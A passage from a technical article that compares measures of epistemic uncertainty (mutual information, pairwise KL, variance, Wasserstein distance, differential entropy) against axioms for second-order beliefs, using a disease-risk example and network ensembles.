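MI compares each candidate θ with the average θ̄, which need not be a candidate itself. If the disease strikes everybody or nobody, θ̄ is 0.5, a value that the doctor has ruled out. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, regard this as the central flaw of MI. The true θ is one of the candidates, they argue, so the average should not stand in for it. Their alternative is the expected pairwise KL divergence,

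EU(Q) = E[KL(θ‖θ′)],

where θ and θ′ are independent draws from Q. The formula itself was not new: *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) had already given it as an alternative measure of EU for numerical predictions.

Writing out the logarithm, then adding and subtracting Σ θ̄_y log₂ θ̄_y, shows how this measure relates to MI:

E[KL(θ‖θ′)] = I(Y;Θ) + E[KL(θ̄‖θ′)].

The last term, the reverse mutual information, is never negative, so the pairwise measure is at least as large as MI. For the new disease, the pairwise measure is 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72 bits. AU is still the average entropy, also 0.72 bits, so TU is 1.44 bits, which exceeds the maximum entropy of 1 bit for two outcomes.

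The excess is the extra log loss a doctor should expect from announcing one candidate picked at random instead of the average. Announcing a random candidate has an expected log loss of 1.44 bits, while announcing the average, 0.5, has a loss of 1 bit. The pairwise measure therefore includes a penalty that a doctor who can average has no reason to incur. Schweighofer and colleagues would reply that the measure is meant to capture the mismatch between a possible model and the true one, not the loss of the best forecast.

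The penalty can be infinite, as it is for the vertex mixture, where the doctor might announce that illness is impossible when everybody with this record is ill. Networks seldom output exactly 0 or 1, but they can come close. If one network gives the patient a probability of 0.001 and another gives 0.999, the pairwise measure is 5 bits and MI is 0.99 bits. If the outputs are 0.000001 and 0.999999, the pairwise measure doubles to 10 bits, while MI barely changes. The disagreement is nearly the same in practical terms, so the pairwise measure depends heavily on how extreme the outputs are, and networks often get that wrong.

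*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) sets out nine possible comparisons, which come from two choices with three options each. The user chooses which model makes the prediction (a given network, the average, or a network drawn at random) and what represents the truth (a given reference model, the average, or every candidate weighted by Q). MI compares a random network with the average, and the pairwise measure compares a random network with every candidate. A hospital that predicts with the average and compares it with every candidate would get the reverse mutual information as EU. For the new disease, EU would be 0.44 bits and AU 1 bit, with the same total of 1.44. Of the three ways to represent the truth, only the average guarantees a finite EU.

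### Differential entropy

The last candidate is the differential entropy of Q itself,

EU(Q) = −∫ q(θ) log₂ q(θ) dθ,

where q is the density of Q. It is popular for networks that output Dirichlet distributions, for which it has a closed form. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) and *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) both describe it as a common measure of "distributional uncertainty", a name for EU in that literature. With the uniform starting belief and ten patients, five of them ill, it falls from 0 to −0.81 bits.

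Differential entropy depends on how much of the simplex Q covers, but not on how far apart the covered regions are. Suppose one doctor's belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 0.2, and another's is uniform over two ranges, 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1. Both beliefs have a differential entropy of −2.32 bits, but the variance is 0.003 for the first and 0.203 for the second.

The formula also needs a density, which an ensemble does not have. If one treats the predictions of ten networks as the only possible values of θ, the differential entropy is minus infinity however much the networks disagree. One could fit a smooth density to the predictions, but the entropy would then depend on the fit.

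### The values side by side

The table gives the EU of the four beliefs under each measure.

| Measure of EU | Uniform on [0, 1] | Half θ = 0, half θ = 1 | Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | Uniform on [0, 0.4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.279 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.068 |
| Label-wise entropy (bits) | 0.557 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.136 |
| Variance of θ | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
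| Wasserstein distance | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected pairwise KL (bits) | 0.721 | ∞ | 0.080 | 0.169 |
| Differential entropy (bits) | 0 | −∞ | −1.32 | −1.32 |

The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The measures disagree most about the vertex mixture. Six of them give it the highest value of the four beliefs, but differential entropy gives it the lowest possible value, the same value it gives a doctor who knows θ exactly.

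The measures also rank the two uniform distributions of width 0.4 differently. Moving the belief from the middle to the edge raises the three measures built on the logarithm of θ, because log loss penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The variance, the Wasserstein distance and differential entropy stay the same, and the zero-one measure drops to zero.

### Non-negativity and certainty (A0 and A1)

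Every Jensen gap satisfies A0, because the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. MI, label-wise entropy, variance and the zero-one measure are all Jensen gaps. They are also zero whenever Q is a Dirac measure, because the average is then over a single point, so all four satisfy A1 as Wimmer and colleagues first wrote it.

The later version of A1 also requires that EU be zero only for Dirac measures. Whether a measure meets this requirement depends on the shape of G. If G is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight segments, any spread in θ produces a gap. G is strictly convex for log loss and squared loss, so MI, label-wise entropy and variance pass. For zero-one loss with two outcomes, G consists of two straight lines that meet at θ = 0.5, so a belief that stays on one side of 0.5 produces no gap. The uniform distribution on [0, 0.4] therefore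 has zero EU without being a Dirac measure, and the zero-one measure fails the "only if" half of A1.

Whether the failure matters depends on the decision. A doctor who only has to name the more likely outcome will say "healthy" for any θ below 0.5, and gains nothing by learning θ exactly. But if the doctor prescribes a drug whenever the risk of illness exceeds 20%, the same belief does not settle whether to prescribe it. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be zero while Q "may still be diffuse".

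The Wasserstein measure satisfies A0 and both halves of A1 because a distance to the set of Dirac measures is never negative and is zero only for members of that set. The pairwise measure averages KL divergences, which are never negative, and it is zero for a Dirac measure. It can't be zero for any other Q because it is at least as large as MI. The pairwise measure can be infinite, which does not violate the wording of A0 but does not fit the later papers' definition of a measure as a function with non-negative real values. In the distance paper, Sale and colleagues object that a measure with infinite values has no interpretable range.

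Differential entropy fails both axioms because it can be negative and is minus infinity, not zero, for a Dirac measure. With ten outcomes, even the uniform distribution has a differential entropy of −18.5 bits, because the simplex has a very small volume.

Raising 2 to the power of the differential entropy would remove the negative values. The four beliefs in the table would then get 1, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and a Dirac measure would get 0. But the vertex mixture and any ensemble treated as a finite list of predictions would also get 0, so the "only if" half of A1 would still fail.

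## Greater spread (axiom A3) and a corrected claim about mutual information

A3 compares a belief with a more spread-out version of it. MI satisfies even the strict form of this axiom. Wimmer and colleagues state in their Proposition 4 that MI violates A3, but four of the five authors later helped to show the strict result.

### The example behind Proposition 4

Wimmer and colleagues expect EU to increase when a belief spreads over a larger range of θ, because the learner then considers more hypotheses likely. In their example, Q has half its probability on θ = 0.45 and half on θ = 0.95, and Q′ is uniform on [0, 1]. A3 does not apply to this pair, because Q′ is not a mean-preserving spread of Q. Such a spread adds noise with conditional mean zero, which leaves the mean unchanged, but here the mean falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

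Even if it did, MI would pass, because it rises from 0.242 to 0.279 bits. The paper's wording is puzzling, because it says that EU should increase in such a case and then objects that EU "actually gets higher rather than lower".

The trouble may come from equating a wider range of candidates with a greater spread. Suppose half of the networks in an ensemble give the patient a probability of 0.1 and half give 0.9. MI is then 0.53 bits. If the predictions instead fill the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 evenly, the mean is still 0.5 and there are many more candidates, but MI is only 0.17 bits. This looks like a failure to anyone who thinks of EU as the number of hypotheses still considered possible. Under the definition in A3, however, the two-candidate belief is more spread out, because we can produce it from the uniform belief by moving each θ to 0.1 or 0.9 with probabilities that keep the average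 at θ. A3 therefore requires the two-candidate belief to have at least as much EU. The intuition about counting hypotheses corresponds to A2, which conflicts with the strict A3.

### Why mutual information satisfies the strict version

Sale and colleagues wrote in a December 2023 footnote to the variance preprint that the earlier claim "seems to be incorrect", and they proved the opposite in an appendix. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average.

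Let X be a θ drawn from Q, and let X′ = X + Z with E[Z | X] = 0. Both have the mean θ̄. MI is the average divergence from that mean, so

EU(Q) = E[f(X)] and EU(Q′) = E[f(X′)], with f(θ) = KL(θ‖θ̄).

The function f is the same in both expressions because the mean has not moved, and it is convex in θ. Now fix one candidate x. The values x + Z average to x, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[f(x + Z) | X = x] ≥ f(x).

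Averaging both sides over x gives EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q), which is the weak version of A3.

The ensemble of ten networks from the definition of A3 illustrates this step. Five networks start at 0.4, where the divergence from the mean of 0.5 is 0.029 bits. One of them then moves to 0, where the divergence is 1 bit, and the other four move to 0.5, where it is zero, so their average divergence rises to 0.2 bits. The average rises by the same amount for the five networks that start at 0.6, so MI for the whole ensemble rises from 0.029 to 0.2 bits.

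The preprint has only "≥". In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues replace it with ">" because the divergence is strictly convex. Their proof claims that the inequality is strict at almost every x, but a spread doesn't guarantee this. If the predictions of four networks move from 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, nothing changes at 0.2 or 0.8, so the two sides are equal there.

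The conclusion still holds. By the repaired definition, at least one component of Z has positive variance. Since Z averages to zero at every x, this variance must come from scatter around a set of candidates with positive probability. The inequality is strict for those candidates and never reverses for the others, so the overall average goes up. In the example with four networks, MI rises from 0.139 to 0.154 bits.

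### Every strictly convex loss gives the same result

The argument extends beyond logarithms because every loss-based measure of EU is a Jensen gap, E[G(θ)] − G(θ̄), with G convex. A mean-preserving spread does not change the second term, and the first term cannot fall, by Jensen's inequality applied to each candidate. So every such measure satisfies the weak A3, and also the strict A3 if G is strictly convex. Hofman and colleagues state the weak inequality for all strictly proper scoring rules.

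If G has a straight segment, the strict version fails, because spreading a Dirac measure from the middle of the segment towards its two ends leaves the gap at zero. A Jensen gap therefore meets the strict A3 exactly when it meets the "only if" half of A1. MI, label-wise entropy and variance meet both conditions. The zero-one measure meets neither. For example, it gives an EU of zero to both the Dirac measure at 0.2 and a spread of that measure, the uniform distribution on [0, 0.4].

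For variance, Sale and colleagues have a direct proof that also shows how much EU increases. For each label k,

Var(X_k + Z_k) = Var(X_k) + Var(Z_k) + 2 Cov(X_k, Z_k).

The covariance is E[X_k Z_k] − E[X_k] E[Z_k]. Both terms are zero because Z_k averages to zero whatever the value of X. The spread therefore adds exactly the variance of the noise to EU. In the ensemble of ten, the variance of θ starts at 0.01. The noise moves one network in five by 0.4 and the rest by 0.1, so its variance is 0.04, which raises the variance of θ to 0.05.

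A3 leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked, even when they have the same mean. Suppose three networks in one hospital's ensemble give 0.2 and three give 0.8, while in another hospital's ensemble one gives 0, four give 0.5 and one gives 1. The first ensemble has higher variance (0.090 against 0.083) but lower MI (0.278 bits against 0.333). Both measures satisfy the strict A3, so neither ensemble can be a spread of the other.

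A 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen explains why. For two different beliefs with the same mean, Q′ is a spread of Q exactly when E[G(θ)] is at least as high under Q′ as under Q for every convex G. So A3 ranks two beliefs only when all the loss-based measures agree on their order.

### Total uncertainty cannot satisfy the strict version

A3 also applies to TU, and here the original criticism is correct. Wimmer and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the entropy of the average prediction violates the strict version. This entropy depends on Q only through θ̄, which a mean-preserving spread does not change, so TU stays the same. The same is true of variance, whose TU is Σ θ̄_k(1 − θ̄_k). Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that TU violates the strict version under every strictly proper loss, because it is always a function of the average prediction. All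 these measures satisfy the weak version, with equality.

If TU is fixed, any increase in EU lowers AU by the same amount, because AU and EU add up to TU. When the ten networks' predictions spread out, TU stays at 1 bit, EU rises by 0.171 bits, and AU falls from 0.971 to 0.8 bits.

Wimmer and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the new disease and the disease that strikes everybody or nobody both have a TU of 1 bit, even though the doctor knows much more about the second disease. They grant that one could call the uncertainty about the patient's illness equal in the two cases. If TU is the lowest expected loss a doctor can achieve knowing only Q, it has to be equal, because the best announcement is 0.5 for both diseases and has the same expected loss. On this reading, TU should not satisfy the strict A3.

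A measure of TU can satisfy the strict version if it includes more than this loss. For example, the TU corresponding to the expected pairwise KL divergence is −Σ θ̄_y E[log₂ θ_y], which rises with every spread as long as it is finite, because −log is strictly convex. The increase comes entirely from the penalty for announcing a random candidate.

In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues state "A3 (strict version)" in their theorems on entropy and variance without limiting it to EU, although they do limit their A2 result to TU. Their proofs show a strict inequality for EU but only the equality TU(Q′) = TU(Q) for total uncertainty. EU therefore satisfies the strict version of A3, and TU satisfies the weak one.

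### The uncorrected claim in later papers

Sale and colleagues repeat the claim that MI fails the spread axiom in the distance paper, which also appeared in December 2023. They say this is because TU and EU both depend on Q only through its mean. That is true of TU, but MI also depends on the average entropy of the candidates, which can differ between beliefs with the same mean.

Papers from 2026 still repeat the claim. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) propose a per-class measure that approximates MI, and they present its strict compliance with A3 as a difference from exact MI. They correctly argue that a spread must increase their measure, because it sums variances with weights that depend only on the mean. But exact MI also strictly satisfies A3.

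Alamri and colleagues list A3 among the axioms used to argue against entropy-based measures, and say that Wimmer and colleagues showed the violations. Their own discussion of A3 is about TU, which fails the strict version. For EU, they derive a Jensen gap with a strictly convex function, from which strict A3 follows in one step. Both papers cite the label-wise paper, but its proof for MI is in an appendix and easy to miss.

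### Measures that do not grow with every spread

The remaining measures do less well on A3 than MI and variance. The table shows how each measure of EU changes when four networks' predictions move from 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. It also gives the strongest version of A3 that each measure satisfies in general.

| Measure of EU | Before | After | Version of A3 satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
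| Mutual information (bits) | 0.278 | 0.325 | strict |
| Label-wise entropy (bits) | 0.556 | 0.650 | strict |
| Variance of θ | 0.090 | 0.100 | strict |
| Expected pairwise KL (bits) | 0.600 | 0.756 | strict while finite |
| Zero-one loss | 0.3 | 0.3 | weak |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.3 | 0.3 | weak |
| Differential entropy | −∞ | −∞ | neither |

The Wasserstein measure is the smallest average distance from the candidates to a single point q. For any fixed q, the distance from θ to q is convex in θ, so a spread cannot reduce its average. Since this holds for every q, a spread cannot reduce the smallest average, and the measure satisfies the weak version of A3.

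The strict version fails because absolute distance grows linearly on each side of q. In the table, the best q is 0.5 both before and after. One of the networks at 0.2 moves 0.1 closer to it and the other moves 0.1 further away, so the changes cancel, and the same happens at 0.8. Sale and colleagues say in their abstract that the measure meets all their criteria, but it can meet only the weak version of the spread criterion. The measure meets the "only if" half of A1 but not the strict A3, so the link between the two is specific to Jensen gaps.

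The distance paper left open whether a spread always strictly increases the expected pairwise KL divergence. It does, unless the measure is already infinite. The measure is the sum of MI and reverse mutual information, E[KL(θ̄‖θ′)]. A spread strictly increases MI, and it cannot reduce reverse mutual information because KL divergence is also convex in its second argument. If one network outputs exactly 0 and another outputs 0.5, the measure is infinite, so no further spread can raise it.

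Differential entropy fails even the weak version. Let Q be uniform on [0.3, 0.7], and move each θ to a uniformly random point in either [0, 0.1] or [0.9, 1], choosing the upper range with probability (θ − 0.05)/0.9. The new values average to θ, so this is a mean-preserving spread. The result is uniform over the two outer ranges, which have a combined width of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the original range. Differential entropy falls from −1.32 to −2.32 bits, while MI rises from 0.04 to 0.73 bits.

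Measures of TU can also fail the weak version. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes measures based on the smallest regions that hold a given share of the probability, and reports that some mean-preserving spreads reduce its measure of TU.

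## Complete ignorance (axiom A2) and the additive split of total uncertainty

A2 requires EU and TU to be greatest when Q is the uniform distribution, as it is for the new disease. This seems reasonable, since it is hard to think of anyone who should have higher EU than a doctor who has seen no cases. Wimmer and colleagues appeal to Laplace's principle of indifference and to the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the least concentrated distribution that fits what one knows.

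### Where mutual information peaks

Wimmer and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that MI violates A2. The uniform belief has an MI of 0.28 bits, whereas the vertex mixture, which describes the disease that strikes everybody or nobody, has an MI of 1 bit. No belief about two outcomes can have a higher MI, because MI is TU minus AU, TU is at most 1 bit and AU is at least zero. A belief reaches 1 bit only if its average prediction is 0.5 and its AU is zero. Entropy is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the vertex mixture with equal weights is the only belief that reaches 1 bit.

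The shortfall grows with the number of outcomes. For a uniform belief over K outcomes, the average entropy in natural-logarithm units is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, so

I(Y;Θ) = ln K − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

The MI of the uniform belief never exceeds 0.42 nats (0.61 bits), however large K is, while the highest possible MI, ln K, grows without limit. The table gives the EU of the uniform belief as a share of the highest EU that any belief can have.

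| Measure of EU | 2 outcomes | 10 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes | A2 for EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 28% | 16% | 6% | fails |
| Label-wise entropy | 28% | 13% | 5% | fails |
| Variance of θ | 33% | 9% | 0.1% | fails |
| Zero-one loss | 50% | 21% | 0.6% | fails |
| Wasserstein distance | 50% | 39% | 37% | fails |
| Expected pairwise KL | maximum infinite | maximum infinite | maximum infinite | fails |
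| Differential entropy | at its maximum | at its maximum | at its maximum | satisfies |

For variance, the share is exactly 1/(K + 1). Toure and Stephens' per-class approximation of MI has the same share, and they list A2 among the axioms it violates.

A2 also applies to TU, and most of the measures satisfy it. Their TU depends only on the average prediction. For the uniform belief, this is the even split, where entropy and its counterparts for the other losses are greatest. But the well-studied disease has the same average prediction and therefore the same TU. As Wimmer and colleagues point out, the uniform belief reaches the maximum because it is symmetric, not because it represents a lack of knowledge.

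Two measures of TU violate A2. The one paired with the expected pairwise KL divergence is 1.44 bits for the uniform belief but infinite for the vertex mixture. Sale and colleagues note this violation in the distance paper. The weighted variance violates A2 when there are three or more labels with unequal weights. For example, if the first of three diagnoses has twice the weight of each of the others, TU is 0.889 for the uniform belief but 0.9 for a belief with average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

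### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance. MI is the average divergence of the candidates from the average prediction. In the vertex mixture, both candidates are 1 bit away from 0.5. Under the uniform belief, half the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, where the divergence is less than 0.19 bits. The uniform belief contains many more candidates, but most of them differ little from the average. Alamri and colleagues describe MI in the same way but don't consider this a fault. They think EU should depend on how far the candidates are from the average, not on how many there are.

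One can defend MI by defining EU as the uncertainty that more data can reduce. If the disease strikes everybody or nobody, the doctor learns θ from the first patient, and TU for the next patient drops from 1 bit to zero. With the new disease, the doctor learns much less from the first patient. If that patient is ill, the average prediction for the next one rises to 2/3, and TU falls only to 0.92 bits. Even after an unlimited number of patients, TU would still average 0.72 bits, because the uncertainty that remains once the doctor knows θ is due to chance. For any Q, MI is the expected reduction in TU from unlimited data, and it is largest for the vertex mixture.

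Wimmer and colleagues accept that one outcome is enough to determine θ in the vertex mixture, and that MI should therefore be at its maximum there. They take this as a sign that MI is the wrong measure of EU. Their intuition is about how far the learner is from knowing θ. The doctor with the vertex mixture will know θ after one case, while the doctor with the new disease will still have a standard deviation of 0.05 for θ after a hundred patients, fifty of them ill.

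How much the learner's uncertainty would fall with more data is a different quantity from how much data the learner still needs. The two usually rise and fall together, but not for the vertex mixture. A hospital would use the first to decide whether to collect cases and the second to plan the size of a study. The usual definition of EU, as uncertainty that comes from ignorance and that data can reduce, covers both.

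### Why A2 rules out the strict A3

The papers that introduced and refined the axioms list A2 alongside the strict version of A3. No measure can satisfy both, and proving this doesn't require a formula for EU.

Take a candidate θ and replace it with certainty about one outcome, choosing outcome k with probability θ_k. With two outcomes, θ = 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0.3. In general, let e_k be the distribution that makes outcome k certain. The average after the replacement is

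Σ θ_k e_k = θ,

so the change has conditional mean zero. Replacing every candidate in this way is therefore a mean-preserving spread.

Now apply this spread to the uniform belief, U. Outcome k becomes certain with probability E[θ_k], which is 1/K, so the result is the vertex mixture with equal weights, V. The noise has positive variance, because almost none of the candidates in U were vertices to begin with. Then:

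- The strict A3 requires EU(V) > EU(U).
- A2 requires EU(U) ≥ EU(V).

These two requirements contradict each other. Both axioms also apply to TU, so the same contradiction arises there.

MI, label-wise entropy and variance satisfy the strict A3, so they must all fail A2. The same derivation weakens Wimmer and colleagues' original criticism that MI violates A2 and A3, because every measure violates at least one of them if A3 is strict.

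Sale and colleagues avoid the conflict in their distance paper by requiring the spread axiom only for EU and a maximum at the uniform belief only for TU.

### What the weak version still forces

Under the weak A3, V must have at least as much EU as U. A2 requires the reverse, so the two must have equal EU. Any belief between them in the ordering by spread must have that EU too.

Suppose a doctor learns that the new disease strikes either at most 10% or at least 90% of people with this record. Half of the doctor's belief is then spread evenly over [0, 0.1] and half over [0.9, 1]. This belief is a mean-preserving spread of U, and V is in turn a mean-preserving spread of this belief. The doctor has excluded four fifths of the possible values of θ, yet EU cannot be lower than it is for U under any measure that satisfies A2 and the weak A3.

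This undermines the reason for A2. Wimmer and colleagues objected that the doctor with the vertex mixture knows more than the doctor who knows nothing, and so should have less EU. Under the weak A3, a measure can at best give the two doctors the same EU.

A few measures do so, including the two-valued measure that is 0 for a Dirac measure and 1 for everything else. A less crude one is the variance of θ capped at 1/12, its value for the uniform belief. For two outcomes, the capped variance satisfies everything that A0, A1, A2, A5 and the weak A3 require of EU, and it shrinks as a learner narrows down θ. But it cannot distinguish between ensembles whose members disagree strongly. If half of the networks give the patient a probability of 0.2 and half give 0.8, the variance is 0.09, which is above the cap, so the capped EU is the same as if half had given 0 and half 1.

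### Measures that peak at the uniform belief

To rank the ignorant doctor strictly above the doctor with the vertex mixture, a measure has to give up even the weak A3. Differential entropy does this. For any Q with a density, it equals

log₂(volume of the simplex) − KL(Q‖U).

The divergence is zero only when Q is U, so only the uniform belief reaches the maximum. With two outcomes, the volume is 1 and the maximum is 0 bits. The spread that turns U into V lowers differential entropy from 0 to minus infinity. Differential entropy also fails A0 and A1.

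The failures of A0 and A1 are avoidable. For numerical predictions, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* proposes to measure EU by the volume of the region where Q is densest, making the region just large enough to hold a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%. For the patient, this measure gives 1 for the uniform belief, 0.4 for the uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7], 0.2 for the belief spread over the two outer ranges, and 0 for a Dirac measure, so it satisfies A0, A2 and the original A1.

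However, the vertex mixture also gets 0, since two points have no length. Moving from [0.3, 0.7] to the two outer ranges is a mean-preserving spread, yet it halves the measure. Volume measures the size of the set of possible values of θ, which fits the intuition behind A2, but it ignores how far apart those values are.

### Does a uniform belief represent ignorance?

A2 would lose its appeal if the uniform distribution did not represent ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues raise this doubt in their closing remarks. They cite *Representing Partial Ignorance* (1996), by Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets, as an example of work that questions whether probability distributions can represent a lack of knowledge.

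The problem is that the same distribution has to represent two different states of knowledge. A second doctor might have a registry of thousands of diseases and know that their rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the new disease is a random draw from the registry, this doctor has good evidence for a uniform Q, and the average AU of 0.72 bits describes the registry. The first doctor has no evidence but ends up with the same Q, so any measure computed from Q, including the average AU, has the same value for both doctors.

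The more outcomes there are, the more strongly the uniform belief implies that no single outcome is likely. For ten outcomes, it implies only a 2% chance that any outcome has a probability above one half. For 1,000 outcomes, the number of labels in the usual version of ImageNet, the chance that any label has a probability above 2% is less than two in a million. A learner that has never seen a photograph has no grounds for being so confident that every photograph is ambiguous. A uniform belief over many outcomes is close to a firm belief that the outcome is mostly chance, so the loss-based measures count most of its uncertainty as aleatoric. This also explains most of the low percentages in the table.

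Which belief counts as uniform also depends on the scale. A doctor could spread belief evenly over the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which logistic regression uses, instead of over θ. If the log-odds are uniform between −10 and 10, the chance that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9 is only 22%, compared with 80% if θ itself is uniform. MI is then 0.76 bits. Complete ignorance on this scale is the limit as the range of log-odds widens. As the range widens, MI approaches 1 bit and the belief approaches the vertex mixture, which Wimmer and colleagues consider well informed.

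Alamri and colleagues argue that log-odds are the more appropriate scale when one measures EU by KL divergence, because equal steps in θ produce a larger divergence near 0 and 1. The principle of maximum entropy doesn't determine which scale to use, since differential entropy also changes with the scale. Harold Jeffreys's rule leads to the same belief on every scale. For two outcomes, it gives a U-shaped distribution with an MI of 0.44 bits. One can still use θ because it is the patient's actual risk, but A2 then depends on that choice as well as on the idea of ignorance.

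In a footnote to the variance preprint, Sale and colleagues add that A2 is "in general hard to satisfy". They don't explain why, but the same paper proves that variance satisfies the strict A3, which makes it impossible for EU to satisfy A2.

### Additivity at the start of learning

A2 also bears on whether AU and EU should add up to TU. The entropy-based measures have this property by a theorem of information theory. Wimmer and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that it describes a learner with little data. Their Proposition 5 rests on four premises:

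1. Before the learner has seen any data, TU is at its maximum.
2. EU is at its maximum then, too.
3. TU and EU are on the same scale, with the same maximum.
4. TU = AU + EU.

At the start of learning, TU and EU both equal their shared maximum, M, so AU = TU − EU = M − M = 0. But the disease may well involve chance. If its true θ is 0.5, the true AU is 1 bit from the beginning, whether or not the doctor knows it. So if AU is positive, one of the premises must be false. Wimmer and colleagues find the first three natural for ideal measures and therefore question additivity.

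The argument does not reveal a contradiction in the standard measures. With a uniform starting belief, their TU is at its maximum of 1 bit, the two parts add up to it, and the maximum of MI is also 1 bit. But their EU starts at 0.28 bits, so the second premise is false for them. This is the same violation of A2, and anyone who rejects A2 can keep additivity.

In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues use the argument in reverse to prove that their measures of EU violate A2. If EU were greatest for the uniform belief, AU would have to be zero there, but it is positive. This step needs the third premise, that EU and TU have the same maximum, which the proof does not mention. The premise holds because the vertex mixture has the maximum TU and no AU, so its EU equals that maximum.

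### Ways to keep the other premises

Wimmer and colleagues suggest several ways to relax additivity. The first is to treat TU − EU as a lower bound on the true AU. Suppose the true θ is 0.3, which makes the true AU 0.88 bits. With ideal measures, TU and EU would both start at 1 bit. As data came in, TU would fall to 0.88 bits and EU to zero. TU − EU would rise from zero to 0.88 bits, so the true AU would always lie between TU − EU and TU.

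The entropy-based measures don't provide such bounds. Before any data are observed, TU minus EU is 0.72 bits, which is too high for a lower bound if the true θ is 0.05, because the true AU is then only 0.29 bits. TU can also be too low for an upper bound. If the true θ is 0.5 and the first patient is ill, TU falls to 0.92 bits, although the true AU is 1 bit.

A second option is subadditivity, which means that TU is at most the sum of AU and EU. A learner could then start with TU and EU at their shared maximum and any amount of AU, as if AU and EU overlapped. The measures in the distance paper, which are not additive, meet this condition for the uniform distribution on [0, 0.4] but not in general. For example, if four networks give the patient a probability of 0.6 and a fifth gives 0.1, TU is 0.5, but AU is 0.34 and EU is 0.1, which add up to only 0.44. Sale and colleagues require only that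 neither AU nor EU exceed TU.

The remaining option is to put TU and EU on different scales. As a precedent, Wimmer and colleagues mention a 2022 decomposition for credal sets by Hüllermeier, Sébastien Destercke and Mohammad Hossein Shaker, in which EU can be twice as high as AU. For second-order distributions, the capped variance would work. For the uniform belief, TU is 0.25, EU is 0.083, its maximum, and AU is 0.167, so A2 and additivity both hold.

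The vertex mixture gets the same three numbers, so its AU is 0.167 even though each candidate makes the outcome certain. This violates A6. Any additive measure whose TU depends only on the average prediction has this problem. If AU is zero for the vertex mixture, its EU equals its TU, and A2 then requires AU to be zero for the uniform belief, which has the same TU.

### Additivity by definition

In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues defend additivity by treating uncertainty as unavoidable loss. They define EU as TU minus AU, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning θ, so AU and EU sum to TU by definition.

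Under this reply, EU no longer has to start at its maximum. A doctor who knows nothing about θ may have little to gain from learning it, if many of the possible values would leave the patient's illness largely to chance. The reply also changes the meaning of AU. In Proposition 5, AU is the true amount of chance in the outcome. Under squared loss, that is 0.0475 if θ is 0.05 and 0.25 if θ is 0.5. In the reply, AU is an average over Q, which is 0.167 for the new disease whatever its true θ is. This definition removes the logical problem, but the estimate of AU still depends on the learner's beliefs.

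Switching from entropy to variance does not remove this dependence either. In the variance preprint, Sale and colleagues say that a key criticism of the entropy-based measures is that TU has an upper limit and AU and EU must add up to TU, which biases the estimate of AU whenever there is EU. They present variance as a way to overcome entropy's drawbacks, but variance also has an upper limit and splits additively. If the average prediction equals the true θ, every loss-based measure underestimates the true AU by exactly EU. With a uniform belief and a true θ of 0.5, that is 0.28 bits under log loss and 0.083 under squared loss.

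Alamri and colleagues add that the sum of AU and EU leaves out any error in the average prediction. They start from an expected loss in which the true probabilities serve as the forecast and the learner's models supply the outcomes. For squared loss, it splits into

(θ̄ − θ*)² + EU + AU,

where θ* is the true θ. People who equate TU with AU + EU therefore drop the first term, the squared bias. Suppose four networks give the patient probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, while the true θ is 0.5. EU is 0.0025 and AU is 0.125, so TU is 0.1275. The squared bias is 0.1225, almost as much again, but the doctor cannot compute it without knowing the true θ.

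## Shifts of location (axioms A4 and A5): variance against mutual information

MI and variance both satisfy A0, A1 and the strict A3 for EU, and both fail A2. Of the two, only variance satisfies A5, which requires EU to stay the same when a belief about θ moves without changing shape.

### One width in three places

Wimmer and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that some location shifts change MI. In their example, the uniform distribution moves from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85. They report an MI of 0.04 bits before the shift and 0.08 after it, so EU appears to double. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. Proposition 3 is still correct, but MI rises by only about 11%. Moving the same distribution to the edge raises MI much more.

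| Belief about θ | TU (bits) | AU (bits) | MI (bits) | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.0133 |
| Uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 | 0.0133 |
| Uniform on [0, 0.4] | 0.722 | 0.654 | 0.068 | 0.0133 |

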